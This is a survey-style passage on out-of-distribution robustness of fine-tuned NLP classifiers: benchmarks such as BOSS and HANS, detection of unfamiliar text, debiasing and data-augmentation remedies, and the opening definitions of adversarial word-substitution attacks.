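Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that the distribution shifts in earlier studies were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks. For each task, they chose a large training dataset and three others that were clearly different from it and hard for models trained on it.

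The classification tasks used a fine-tuned T5-base, which has about twice as many parameters as BERT base and combines an encoder with a text generator. The results are therefore indirect evidence about BERT-style classifiers. The table compares T5-base's accuracy with that of GPT-3.5, a generative model that received an instruction but no examples.

| Task | Test data | Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-3.5 |
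|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (T5's training source) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| | SST, film reviews | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| | SemEval, tweets | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| | DynaSent, deliberately difficult sentences | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| Inference | MNLI (T5's training source) | 89.4 | 68.8 |
| | WANLI, pairs drafted by a model and revised by people | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| | ContractNLI, legal contracts | 37.1 | 50.8 |
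| | ANLI, pairs written to fool a model | 36.2 | 46.8 |

Both tasks have three labels, so guessing would score about 33%. T5 was barely better than that on contracts and on ANLI.

The 3-billion-parameter T5 did better than T5-base on inference. It scored 46.0% on ANLI and 44.6% on contracts, although it was only about a point more accurate than T5-base on MNLI. On sentiment, it gained less than four points on DynaSent and lost one on SST. Greater size can therefore help with a hard shift, even though it did not reduce BERT's losses on milder ones.

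Yuan and colleagues also found that accuracy on a new source often rose with accuracy on the training source. For some pairs of sources, accuracy on the new source grew slowly at first and then much faster. On inference tasks, it often fell before it rose. They suggest that models first learn shortcuts, which help only on the training source, and later learn more about the task. This fits Du and colleagues' account of shortcuts, but the accuracy curves alone don't show which features the models used.

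For one pair of datasets, though, models that did better on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments to be labelled toxic or not, did worse on AdvCivil, an adversarial test set for the same task. Yuan and colleagues again blame shortcuts, but a difference in the proportion of toxic comments would be a simpler explanation. One untuned generative model scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while another scored 89.7% and 20.2%. We would expect roughly these scores if the first model labelled nearly everything toxic, the second labelled almost nothing toxic, and about 10% of Civil Comments but 80% of AdvCivil were toxic. Merely labelling fewer comments toxic would then raise a classifier's score on Civil Comments and lower it on AdvCivil. The fine-tuned T5's 87.2% on Civil Comments would also be slightly worse than the score for labelling every comment "not toxic".

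### Which tests remain hard

Some distribution shifts that researchers still used in 2023 were no longer difficult. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairings of training and test data. They then fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Four were BERT-style encoders (RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, each in two sizes).

A shift counted as largely solved if at least one model scored above 90% on the training source and lost no more than three points on the new one. Fourteen pairings of training and new source qualified, and in most of them a small model was enough. For example, DeBERTaV3-base trained on IMDb scored 91.4% on IMDb and 91.1% on SST-2. A large RoBERTa trained on IMDb did better on Amazon reviews than on IMDb. The criterion is generous, since only one of the 19 models has to meet it, and the others may still handle the shift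 badly.

Other shifts remained difficult for every model. All the models trained on MNLI lost about 15 points or more on DNLI, which contains inference pairs from dialogues. Nearly all the pairings for fact-checking and paraphrase recognition also remained difficult.

Gupta and colleagues looked at challenge sets separately, using only models that were at least 85% accurate on their training source. The table gives the best accuracy any of these models reached.

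| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | none (6.8 higher) |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| ANLI, first round | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9 | 42.2 |

PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Can a dog chase a cat?" and "Can a cat chase a dog?". With two labels, a score of 50.9% is close to chance. In contrast, the best models now do well on the overlap part of HANS. Even DeBERTaV3-base, with 184 million parameters, scored 98.5% on it. The other two parts of HANS remain hard, so a model that has stopped relying on one shortcut may still rely on a related one.

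Better training data seems to help. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on WANLI was only 78.3% accurate on WANLI, but its accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS. However, Gupta and colleagues judged collapse by the gap between the WANLI and HANS scores, and a low WANLI score makes a small gap easier to achieve.

A classifier can also score well on an ordinary test set but fail on simple cases. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests one capability at a time. Some of its tests use simple examples with an obvious answer. Others make a small edit and check that the prediction stays the same, or that it changes as it should. Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on models trained to recognise duplicate questions. All the models were at least about 89% accurate on the ordinary QQP test data, but each scored above 95% on fewer than half of the CheckList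 tests. On seven tests, covering five capabilities, no model scored above 60%.

Larger models generally did better on CheckList, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. The newer 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did not improve on the largest T5.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies could support very different conclusions about how well fine-tuned classifiers generalise. On natural language inference alone, performance does not drop between telephone conversations and letters, but it drops by 1 point between MNLI and SNLI, 15 points on dialogues and 53 points on ANLI. The models differ, but differences in the test data probably matter more.

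Hendrycks and colleagues mostly used natural divisions of existing datasets, and some of the shifts they tested were as mild as a change of cuisine. Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose hard sources. ANLI and DynaSent are even more selective, because their creators looked for sentences that would mislead a model. A large average loss on BOSS therefore shows that severe failures exist, but a typical new source may not cause one. A classifier with small losses on Yelp may still fail on tweets.

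Benchmarks built for the same purpose can also differ in difficulty. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 13 datasets for testing models on new sources. Gupta and colleagues point out that it includes SNLI, which models trained on MNLI already handle well, but not the dialogue pairs on which those models fail. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still recommends BOSS as one of the more challenging suites.

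Accuracy may also fall both because the new text is unlike the training text and because it is harder for any model. GPT-3.5's scores give a rough idea of how much harder it is. GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned on MNLI for this test, scored 22 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI. If ANLI is harder by about that much, difficulty could account for a large part of T5's 53-point loss. On sentiment, GPT-3.5 scored only 11 points lower on DynaSent than on Amazon reviews, while T5 lost 44, so the change of source probably explains more of that loss. These estimates are crude, since a test can be hard for one kind of model and not for another.

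The labels may change as well. BOSS's sentiment task includes a neutral label, which the SST-2 and IMDb tests leave out. The extra label makes its SST test harder and partly explains why T5 scored 75% on film reviews while BERT scored 88%.

### Fine-tuned and generative models on new sources

In the BOSS table, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the fine-tuned T5 on both training sources but more accurate on five of the six new sources. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a small model works better when there is plenty of data from the target source, and that a large generative model is often better when the text comes from a different source.

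They caution that generative models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining, which would inflate their scores. Nobody outside OpenAI could check which datasets were new to GPT-3.5. But much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.5 since 2023, so the table probably understates the current advantage of generative models on new sources.

More recent comparisons of encoders and generative models mostly use familiar text. Valdes Gonzalez, for example, compared RoBERTa with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text from RoBERTa's training sources, so the results do not show how the two would compare on sources new to RoBERTa. Recent encoders still have trouble with new sources. Piccolo and colleagues found higher calibration errors on such text in their 2026 tests on emotions.

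### Recognising text that fits no label

A program can handle texts that fit no label by rejecting the classifier's low-confidence predictions. Confidence is usually measured by the maximum softmax probability. If such texts tend to get lower confidence than ordinary ones, a threshold can separate the two.

To measure how well this works, researchers mix ordinary test examples with foreign ones and set the threshold $t$ high enough to catch 95% of the foreign texts. The false alarm rate at 95% recall is the share of ordinary texts that also fall below it:

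$$\text{FAR95} = P(\text{confidence} < t \mid \text{ordinary}), \quad \text{where } P(\text{confidence} < t \mid \text{foreign}) = 0.95$$

A random score would give a rate of 95%. The AUROC, which earlier measured how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, here measures how often an unfamiliar text gets lower confidence than a familiar one.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and gave them texts from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, photo captions and news sentences. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

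| Model | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| LSTM | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| Convolutional network | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 43.0 | 88.7 |

Pretrained models were much better at detecting unfamiliar text than the older models, some of which did no better than chance. But a program using BERT base to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts would also reject a third of the genuine reviews.

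RoBERTa was clearly the most accurate model when transferred between SST-2 and IMDb, but it raised more false alarms than BERT. Its false alarm rate on the news sentences was 65%. Its AUROC was still as good as BERT's because AUROC compares all the texts, whereas the false alarm rate depends on the few foreign texts that receive the highest confidence. The false alarm rate is more relevant for a program that must catch nearly all foreign texts.

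### Confident predictions on scrambled sentences

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested how a model handles meaningless text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five datasets and then damaged the test examples in nine ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically, shuffling them, or deleting the half of the words that mattered least to the prediction. For inference and paraphrase tasks, they damaged only one text in each pair.

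One film-review sentence described "a by-the-numbers effort" that would do little for a franchise. RoBERTa labelled the sentence negative with 99.96% confidence, and with 99.92% confidence after the researchers sorted the words alphabetically.

On MNLI, shuffling the words of the second sentence left the predicted label unchanged in 79% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Across all types of corruption, mean confidence on MNLI was about 95%, down from 98% on the intact examples. Mean confidence on corrupted film reviews was 99%.

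Gupta and colleagues argue that damaged text has no correct label, so a reliable classifier should choose at random and with low confidence. Their human tests support this for inference. People judged about 93% of the damaged sentences meaningless. When asked to label damaged inference pairs as best they could, they matched the original label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact pairs.

Keeping the same label after the words are shuffled is less clearly a mistake in sentiment classification, because shuffled reviews evidently still contain a good deal of information about sentiment. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a model that only counts words, and so ignores their order, scored 81% on SST-2. The classifiers' near-certain confidence in their labels for shuffled reviews is harder to justify.

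Word order also mattered little in training. RoBERTa trained only on MNLI examples with their words shuffled was 84.6% accurate on normal examples, compared with 87.3% after normal training. This suggests that most of a model's accuracy on MNLI does not require grammar, which is consistent with BERT's failures on HANS.

Changing the encoder made little difference. BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet all kept their original labels on about 67% to 70% of the damaged MNLI examples, and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did so slightly more often than the base versions. Even ESIM, an older network that processes words in sequence, kept its original labels on 74%.

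Gupta and colleagues found that label smoothing, focal loss and temperature scaling improved calibration on MNLI but barely changed how often the predicted label stayed the same after the text was damaged. Temperature scaling could not affect this, because it never changes the predicted label. A better test is whether the corrected confidence can be used to detect damaged text. With a threshold on temperature-scaled confidence, they detected 58% of the damaged MNLI examples but only 36% of the damaged film reviews.

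Adding damaged examples to the training data under a new label, "invalid", worked much better. RoBERTa then recognised 97% of the damaged examples on MNLI and 96% on film reviews, while its accuracy on normal text fell by one to two points. The test used the same nine kinds of damage as the training, though some of the benefit carried over to other kinds. Learning to recognise scrambled reviews may still not help a classifier reject well-written text that is off-topic, such as a soup recipe.

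### Training on noisy copies

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *NoiER*, used noisy text to improve the detection of text that is meaningful but unlike the training data. They first fine-tuned BERT and four similar models on three datasets: AG News headlines, headlines labelled as real or fake news, and tweets about COVID-19 labelled with five grades of sentiment. They then tested the headline classifiers on tweets and the tweet classifiers on headlines, to see whether the models' confidence distinguished unfamiliar text from familiar text.

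A BERT classifier for tweets with five sentiment grades was usually more confident about headlines, which were foreign to its task, than about genuine tweets. This is probably because neighbouring grades, such as negative and extremely negative, are hard to tell apart, which lowers confidence on genuine tweets. A plainly worded headline, however, may look clearly neutral.

Their method, noise entropy regularisation, makes a noisy copy of each training example by deleting words, shuffling them or replacing some with random ones. It then adds a term to the loss:

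$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_y + \text{JSD}(\tilde{p}, u)$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the classifier's probabilities for the noisy copy, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero only when they are identical. The classifier therefore learns to make confident predictions on real examples and uncertain ones on noisy examples. Kong and colleagues' second regulariser served the same purpose but altered the input vectors rather than the words.

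The table gives the AUROC for separating foreign text from familiar text. "Naive Bayes" is a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

| Training source | Naive Bayes | BERT | BERT with all types of noise | BERT with the best noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83 | 76 | 81 | 92 |
| Real and fake news | 52 | 58 | 80 | 82 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 73 | 41 | 87 | 91 |

With all three types of noise, detection improved on every dataset, while F1 fell by about one point. Before the correction, BERT did worse than naive Bayes on two of the three datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite when they compared BERT with word counts on SST-2. As with accuracy, a result on one pair of sources is weak evidence about another pair.

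The results depended heavily on the type of noise. For DistilBERT trained on AG News, replacing words raised AUROC to 94, but deleting words lowered it to 65, well below the score without noise. On the tweets, deletion worked best and replacement worst. Jang and Lukasiewicz set the amount of noise using a score that compares familiar with foreign text. A developer with no examples of the foreign text couldn't calculate that score and would have to guess, so using all three types of noise would be safer.

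### Distances between internal vectors

A classifier's confidence depends only on the gaps between its logits, so it leaves out much of what the encoder computes. Suppose the summary vector had only two numbers, with positive reviews near (2, 0) and negative ones near (−2, 0), and the output layer used only the first number. A recipe at (2, 9) would be far from every review, but the classifier would give it the same confidence as a typical positive review.

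Distance-based detectors look at the whole vector instead. They calculate the mean vector $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The score for a new text with vector $h$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little. If the reviews vary by about one unit in both directions, the recipe scores 81, while most reviews score below 6. The method needs only one pass through the training data to calculate the means and the covariance, with no retraining.

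*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that, with RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance detected out-of-domain requests to a digital assistant better than the model's confidence did on every dataset tested. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) also reports that this distance was the best of several scores on average and far better than confidence.

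The second paper also added a training loss that pulls the vectors of examples with the same label together and pushes those with different labels at least a fixed margin apart. This makes the clusters tighter, so foreign text is more likely to fall outside them. The average false alarm rate with the Mahalanobis distance fell from 7.3% to 1.7%, with no noticeable drop in accuracy on the main task. A similar loss without the margin did not generally help. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) used Mahalanobis distances as inputs to a detector that needs only unlabelled text from the familiar source.

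A large distance means that a text is unusual, but not that the predicted label is wrong. BERT trained on IMDb labelled 88% of SST-2 sentences correctly, so a detector that rejected them all would discard about seven correct labels for every mistake it prevented. Such detectors are useful for the soup recipe, which has no correct label. For restaurant reviews, a developer learns more by labelling a few hundred and counting the classifier's mistakes.

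## Training for better generalisation

To get a classifier to label unfamiliar text correctly, not just detect it, developers have to change the training examples, the loss, or the pretrained model they start from. Researchers have tested most of these methods on HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut. HANS scores are therefore the easiest way to compare the methods, but a better score does not guarantee better accuracy on ordinary new text.

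### Adding examples that break the shortcut

If a shortcut works on nearly all the training examples, the obvious remedy is to add examples on which it fails. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT reached 100% on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

To check whether BERT had merely memorised the 30 HANS templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out a different six templates and testing BERT on those. The table shows some of the results, with BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI alone for comparison.

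| Template left out | Entailed? | MNLI alone | With the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | no | 0% | 100% |
| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker" | no | 22% | 98% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | no | 0% | 0% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | no | 39% | 8% |
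| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | yes | 100% | 0% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | yes | 100% | 3% |

Average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 templates where the answer is "not entailed", but fell from 97% to 73% on the 15 where it is "entailed". In some cases BERT seems to have replaced one crude rule with another. For example, when McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed passives, the training set still contained passives that were not entailments, and BERT may have learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

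The added pairs also helped on a separate dataset of comparisons, which no HANS template covers. Each pair in this dataset matches a sentence like "the cat is not nastier than the dog" with the same sentence reversed. On pairs where the answer is "not entailed", BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on long pairs because most HANS sentences are short.

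*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) used simulations to study when such counterexamples work. The counterexamples became less effective as the feature the model should use became harder to extract from the text. This is consistent with BERT's trouble with passives in Min and colleagues' experiments.

### Counterfactual edits

Counterfactual editing, unlike writing HANS-like examples, does not require the developer to know the shortcut in advance. A person takes a labelled example and changes as little as possible to make a different label correct, such as by turning "The food was wonderful" into "The food was dreadful". The two versions share nearly all their surface cues, so the shared cues should no longer predict the label.

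Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether counterfactually edited training data improves generalisation. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI examples, on the same examples expanded to 8,300 with crowdworkers' edits, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On MNLI, the expanded set gave better results than the original 1,700 but no better than the 8,300 ordinary examples.

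The edits also made one shortcut worse. When the hypothesis ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true", RoBERTa did worse after training on the edited collection than on either of the others. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This is plausible, since adding "not" is a quick way to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

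Small edits also produce repetitive data. The edited collection contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. This repetition may limit generalisation, and *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supports this. Its freer machine-written counterfactuals improved sentiment classifiers' accuracy on new sources more than minimal edits did.

Huang and colleagues' result implies that if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, the money is better spent on new examples. Their training sets were only about 2% of the size of MNLI's, too small for RoBERTa to get even 3% of HANS-style examples right. The experiment therefore does not show what edited examples would add to a large training set.

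### WANLI

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built WANLI, a new inference dataset, from the most informative parts of MNLI. They first trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and picked out the quarter of examples on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training. A model quickly learns examples that fit a shortcut, so those on which its confidence varies should include more exceptions. For each selected example, they found four similar ones with the same label and gave all five to GPT-3, an early large generative model, which wrote new pairs with the same pattern. From an MNLI pair about a 5% and a 95% chance, it produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

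They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most between saved versions of the model. Two crowdworkers then labelled each pair and could revise it. The workers revised only 3.5% of the 107,885 pairs in the final dataset. In pilot studies, workers with more freedom to rewrite had often brought back the familiar shortcuts.

The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy after training on MNLI, on WANLI, or on both.

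| Test set | MNLI | WANLI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 78.1 | 89.3 | 82.0 |
| ANLI | 32.4 | 41.1 | 36.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.7 | 81.4 | 68.4 |
| BIG-Bench inference tasks | 64.7 | 85.2 | 70.8 |
| NQ-NLI (answers to real search questions) | 62.3 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| FEVER-NLI (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 68.3 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

WANLI has about a quarter as many training examples as MNLI, but training on it gave better results on all eight outside test sets that Liu and colleagues tried. The gains ranged from 29 points on QNLI to less than two on NQ-NLI and FEVER-NLI. On every set except FEVER-NLI, WANLI alone also did better than WANLI and MNLI combined, so MNLI's many easy examples seem to do some harm. Adding FEVER-NLI's own training examples to MNLI raised accuracy on FEVER-NLI to 76.9%. When the target source is known, labelled examples from it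 can therefore help much more than a better general dataset.

WANLI also contains shortcuts. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 41.6% of examples correctly, compared with 49.6% on an MNLI sample of the same size and 33% by chance. Words such as "second" and "was" also predict the label, for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues could not test which of their steps produced the improvement because each version of the dataset would have been expensive to collect.

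The large T5 that Gupta and colleagues trained on WANLI stayed accurate on counterfactually edited SNLI pairs and on SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, as it had on HANS. This supports the claim that WANLI is better training data, although T5 was about 30 times the size of RoBERTa-large.

A cheaper approach filters machine-written examples to weaken known correlations, without human involvement. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports gains of up to 13.3 points on HANS, but only 2.9 for RoBERTa-large. Liu and colleagues found a similarly small gain of 2.4 points when they trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI with this data added.

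### Learning what a shallow model cannot

Another group of methods keeps the training data and changes the loss. Product of experts starts with a deliberately weak model that can use only the suspected shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a simple linear classifier on MNLI using only measures of word overlap, such as whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They then trained BERT so that the two models' combined prediction matched the labels:

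$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

In this formula, $p$ contains BERT's predicted probabilities and $b$ contains the shallow model's. It multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the products to sum to one. Training updates only BERT's weights, and BERT then makes predictions without the shallow model.

Suppose 89 of 100 MNLI pairs with full word overlap are entailments, and contradiction and neutral count as one label. The shallow model gives entailment a probability of 0.89 on every pair. If BERT gives each label 0.5, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.445 for entailment and 0.055 for the other label, which normalise to 0.89 and 0.11. The loss is then 0.12 on each entailment and 2.21 on each of the other pairs.

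The slope of the loss is one minus the combined probability of the right label. Each of the 89 entailments therefore pushes BERT towards "entailment" with a strength of 0.11, and each of the 11 other pairs pushes it away with a strength of 0.89. The pushes cancel, since 89 × 0.11 = 11 × 0.89, so BERT can lower the loss only by learning to separate the two groups by something other than overlap. In ordinary training, every pair would push with a strength of 0.5, and the 89 entailments would outweigh the other 11 pairs.

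Reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the shallow model gives to the right label, so here the entailments would get a weight of 0.11 and the others 0.89. Clark and colleagues used BERT to compare both methods with a "learned mixture", in which BERT also learns how much weight to give the shallow model's prediction on each example.

| Training method | HANS | MNLI |
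|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Learned mixture | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Learned mixture with a penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |

The methods that helped most on HANS also lowered MNLI scores by about a point. Some loss is expected because word overlap does help predict MNLI's labels. However, the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs, and the overlap score varied by 50 points across McCoy and colleagues' 100 retrained BERTs, which alone is enough to change the overall HANS score by about eight points.

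Each method also fails in its own way. Clark and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in MNLI and trained an older recurrent network on it. Product of experts overcorrected when the text also contained clues to where the shortcut was unreliable. On examples where the shortcut was unreliable, the network gave the label it indicated a probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for a neutral model. Reweighting did badly when the shortcut only ruled out one of the three labels, because the shallow model then gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which made the weights nearly equal.

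The learned mixture avoids overcorrection, but BERT can learn to ignore the shallow model, which removes the correction altogether. The penalty discourages this. Clark and colleagues chose its strength using the test set, so the 66.2 is probably too high.

All these versions require a developer to know the shortcut. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) trains a classifier on what a biased model leaves unexplained. Its best HANS results came from using a biased model built by hand around word overlap. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-built model with a weak one, assuming that a weak model will learn the shortcuts without being designed to. This also gave significant gains on HANS pairs that are not entailments, with a small loss of accuracy on familiar text.

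### Training for the worst group

An average loss can hide a small group of examples that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \, \max_g \, \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \text{loss}_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. MNLI has 2,158 full-overlap pairs that are entailments and 261 that are not. If the average loss is 0.1 in the larger group and 2.0 in the smaller, ordinary training minimises the average over all these pairs, which is 0.31, while Group DRO minimises the higher group loss, which is 2.0.

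This requires a group label for every training example. "Just train twice" avoids that by training a classifier, finding the training examples it gets wrong, and giving them more weight in a second round. Deep feature reweighting needs group labels but takes little compute, because it freezes the encoder and retrains only the output layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several such methods in 2026 on the toxicity dataset CivilComments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments mentioning each of eight demographic identities, which makes 16 groups. Ordinary BERT was 92.6% accurate overall but only 59.0% on its worst group. Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.0%. They formed the training groups from word patterns that their system found automatically, and still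 matched an earlier result of 70.1% that relied on hand-labelled groups.

The same method did not help with natural language inference. Retraining only BERT's output layer lowered its MNLI score by 3.4 points without making the classifier more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that an output layer cannot undo syntactic shortcuts that the frozen encoder has spread across all three labels. "Just train twice" did not work on CivilComments because BERT made too few training errors, about 3%, for the second round to be effective.

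### Pretraining and adversarial training

Changing the pretrained model is often the easiest remedy. RoBERTa, with its broader pretraining, did better than BERT on film reviews from new sources and on HANS. On CivilComments, however, its worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was 55.7%, three points below BERT's. Better pretraining can teach an encoder more about word order, but the model learns the link between identity terms and toxicity from the fine-tuning data.

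Adversarial training changes both the inputs and the loss. At each step it searches for a small shift $\delta$ in the word vectors that makes the loss as large as possible, then trains the classifier on the shifted example:

$$\min_\theta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \, \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \, \text{loss}_\theta(x_i + \delta,\, y_i)$$

Adversarial training is usually used to defend against deliberate edits, but in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) applied it to BERT and tested the classifiers on text from new sources.

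| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 90.1 | 91.5 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| MNLI telephone calls → letters | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| MNLI telephone calls → face-to-face talk | 81.6 | 83.6 |

These gains of one or two points required extra computation but did not lower accuracy on the training source, which stayed the same or rose by up to half a point. On sentence similarity, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for BERT trained on headlines and tested on other news sentences, but fell slightly for BERT trained on video captions and tested on image captions.

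Yi and colleagues also prove that a model whose loss barely changes under small input shifts will do well on any source close enough to the training one. They measure closeness by how far the training examples would have to move to become the new ones, and point out that the guarantee becomes meaningless when this distance is large. Restaurant reviews differ from film reviews by more than small shifts in word vectors, so the proof is probably of little use for such a change of source. The measured gains are better evidence, but they come from mild shifts.

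Yi and colleagues tested adversarial pretraining only on images, where it made a classifier about one point more accurate on corrupted pictures than ordinary pretraining did. For text, they showed only that small input shifts change RoBERTa's internal vectors less than BERT's, and BERT's less than an untrained network's. They suggest this is one reason pretrained encoders perform better on text from new sources.

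### Gains on text that nobody designed to mislead

Clark and colleagues built their shallow model around word overlap and then tested BERT on a challenge set about word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) provide a broader check by testing the same classifiers on SNLI, an ordinary dataset from a different source. Their figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Training method | HANS | SNLI |
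|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 52.4 | 80.1 |
| | Product of experts | 63.8 | 80.2 |
| | Product of experts, rare groups weighted up | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| | Worst-group loss with a further penalty | 59.6 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| | Product of experts | 78.0 | 84.7 |
| | Product of experts, rare groups weighted up | 78.6 | 84.4 |

Both versions of product of experts improved BERT's HANS score by more than 11 points and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. They made no measurable difference on SNLI. After training with product of experts, BERT scored between 23% and 30% on the three rounds of ANLI and RoBERTa scored between 27% and 32%, all below the 33% expected from guessing. "Just train twice" lowered BERT's SNLI accuracy to 75.4%.

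The benefit may not even extend to other known shortcuts. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) compared methods of this kind on BERT, alone and in combination. On one of its tests for shortcuts in the hypothesis, every score fell between 70.9 and 72.6.

WANLI is the most encouraging exception, since it improved performance on test sets built for several different purposes. It is also the only one of these remedies that replaced the whole training set rather than targeting one shortcut.

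The evidence on newer encoders is indirect. Ravuru and Srivastava still used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier research had established which shortcuts those two models use. RoBERTa's gains on HANS were only about a third of BERT's, as one would expect if better pretraining had already removed part of the problem. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, DeBERTaV3-base already handled the overlap part of HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, so a remedy for word overlap could correct almost nothing there. The subsequence and constituent parts remain hard and would be a more informative test.

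## How adversarial word changes break a classifier

An adversarial attack, unlike a challenge set such as HANS, searches for edits to each text that make a particular classifier mislabel it. These attacks have cut BERT's accuracy from over 90% to below 15% on several standard datasets.

### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example must change the prediction but keep the text's true label. No program can check the true label directly, so most attacks use a similarity score in its place. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require an edited text $x'$ to satisfy

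$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(x, x') \ge \epsilon$$

where $F$ gives the predicted label, Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses.

Attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit texts, called queries, and read the output, which in most of these studies includes the confidence as well as the label.

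### Why words are harder to search than pixels

A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker with access to the model's gradients can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) did this to a small handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.6% accurate on the original images. One step that changed each pixel by at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered its accuracy to 60.2%, and twenty smaller steps within the same limit lowered it to 32.5%.

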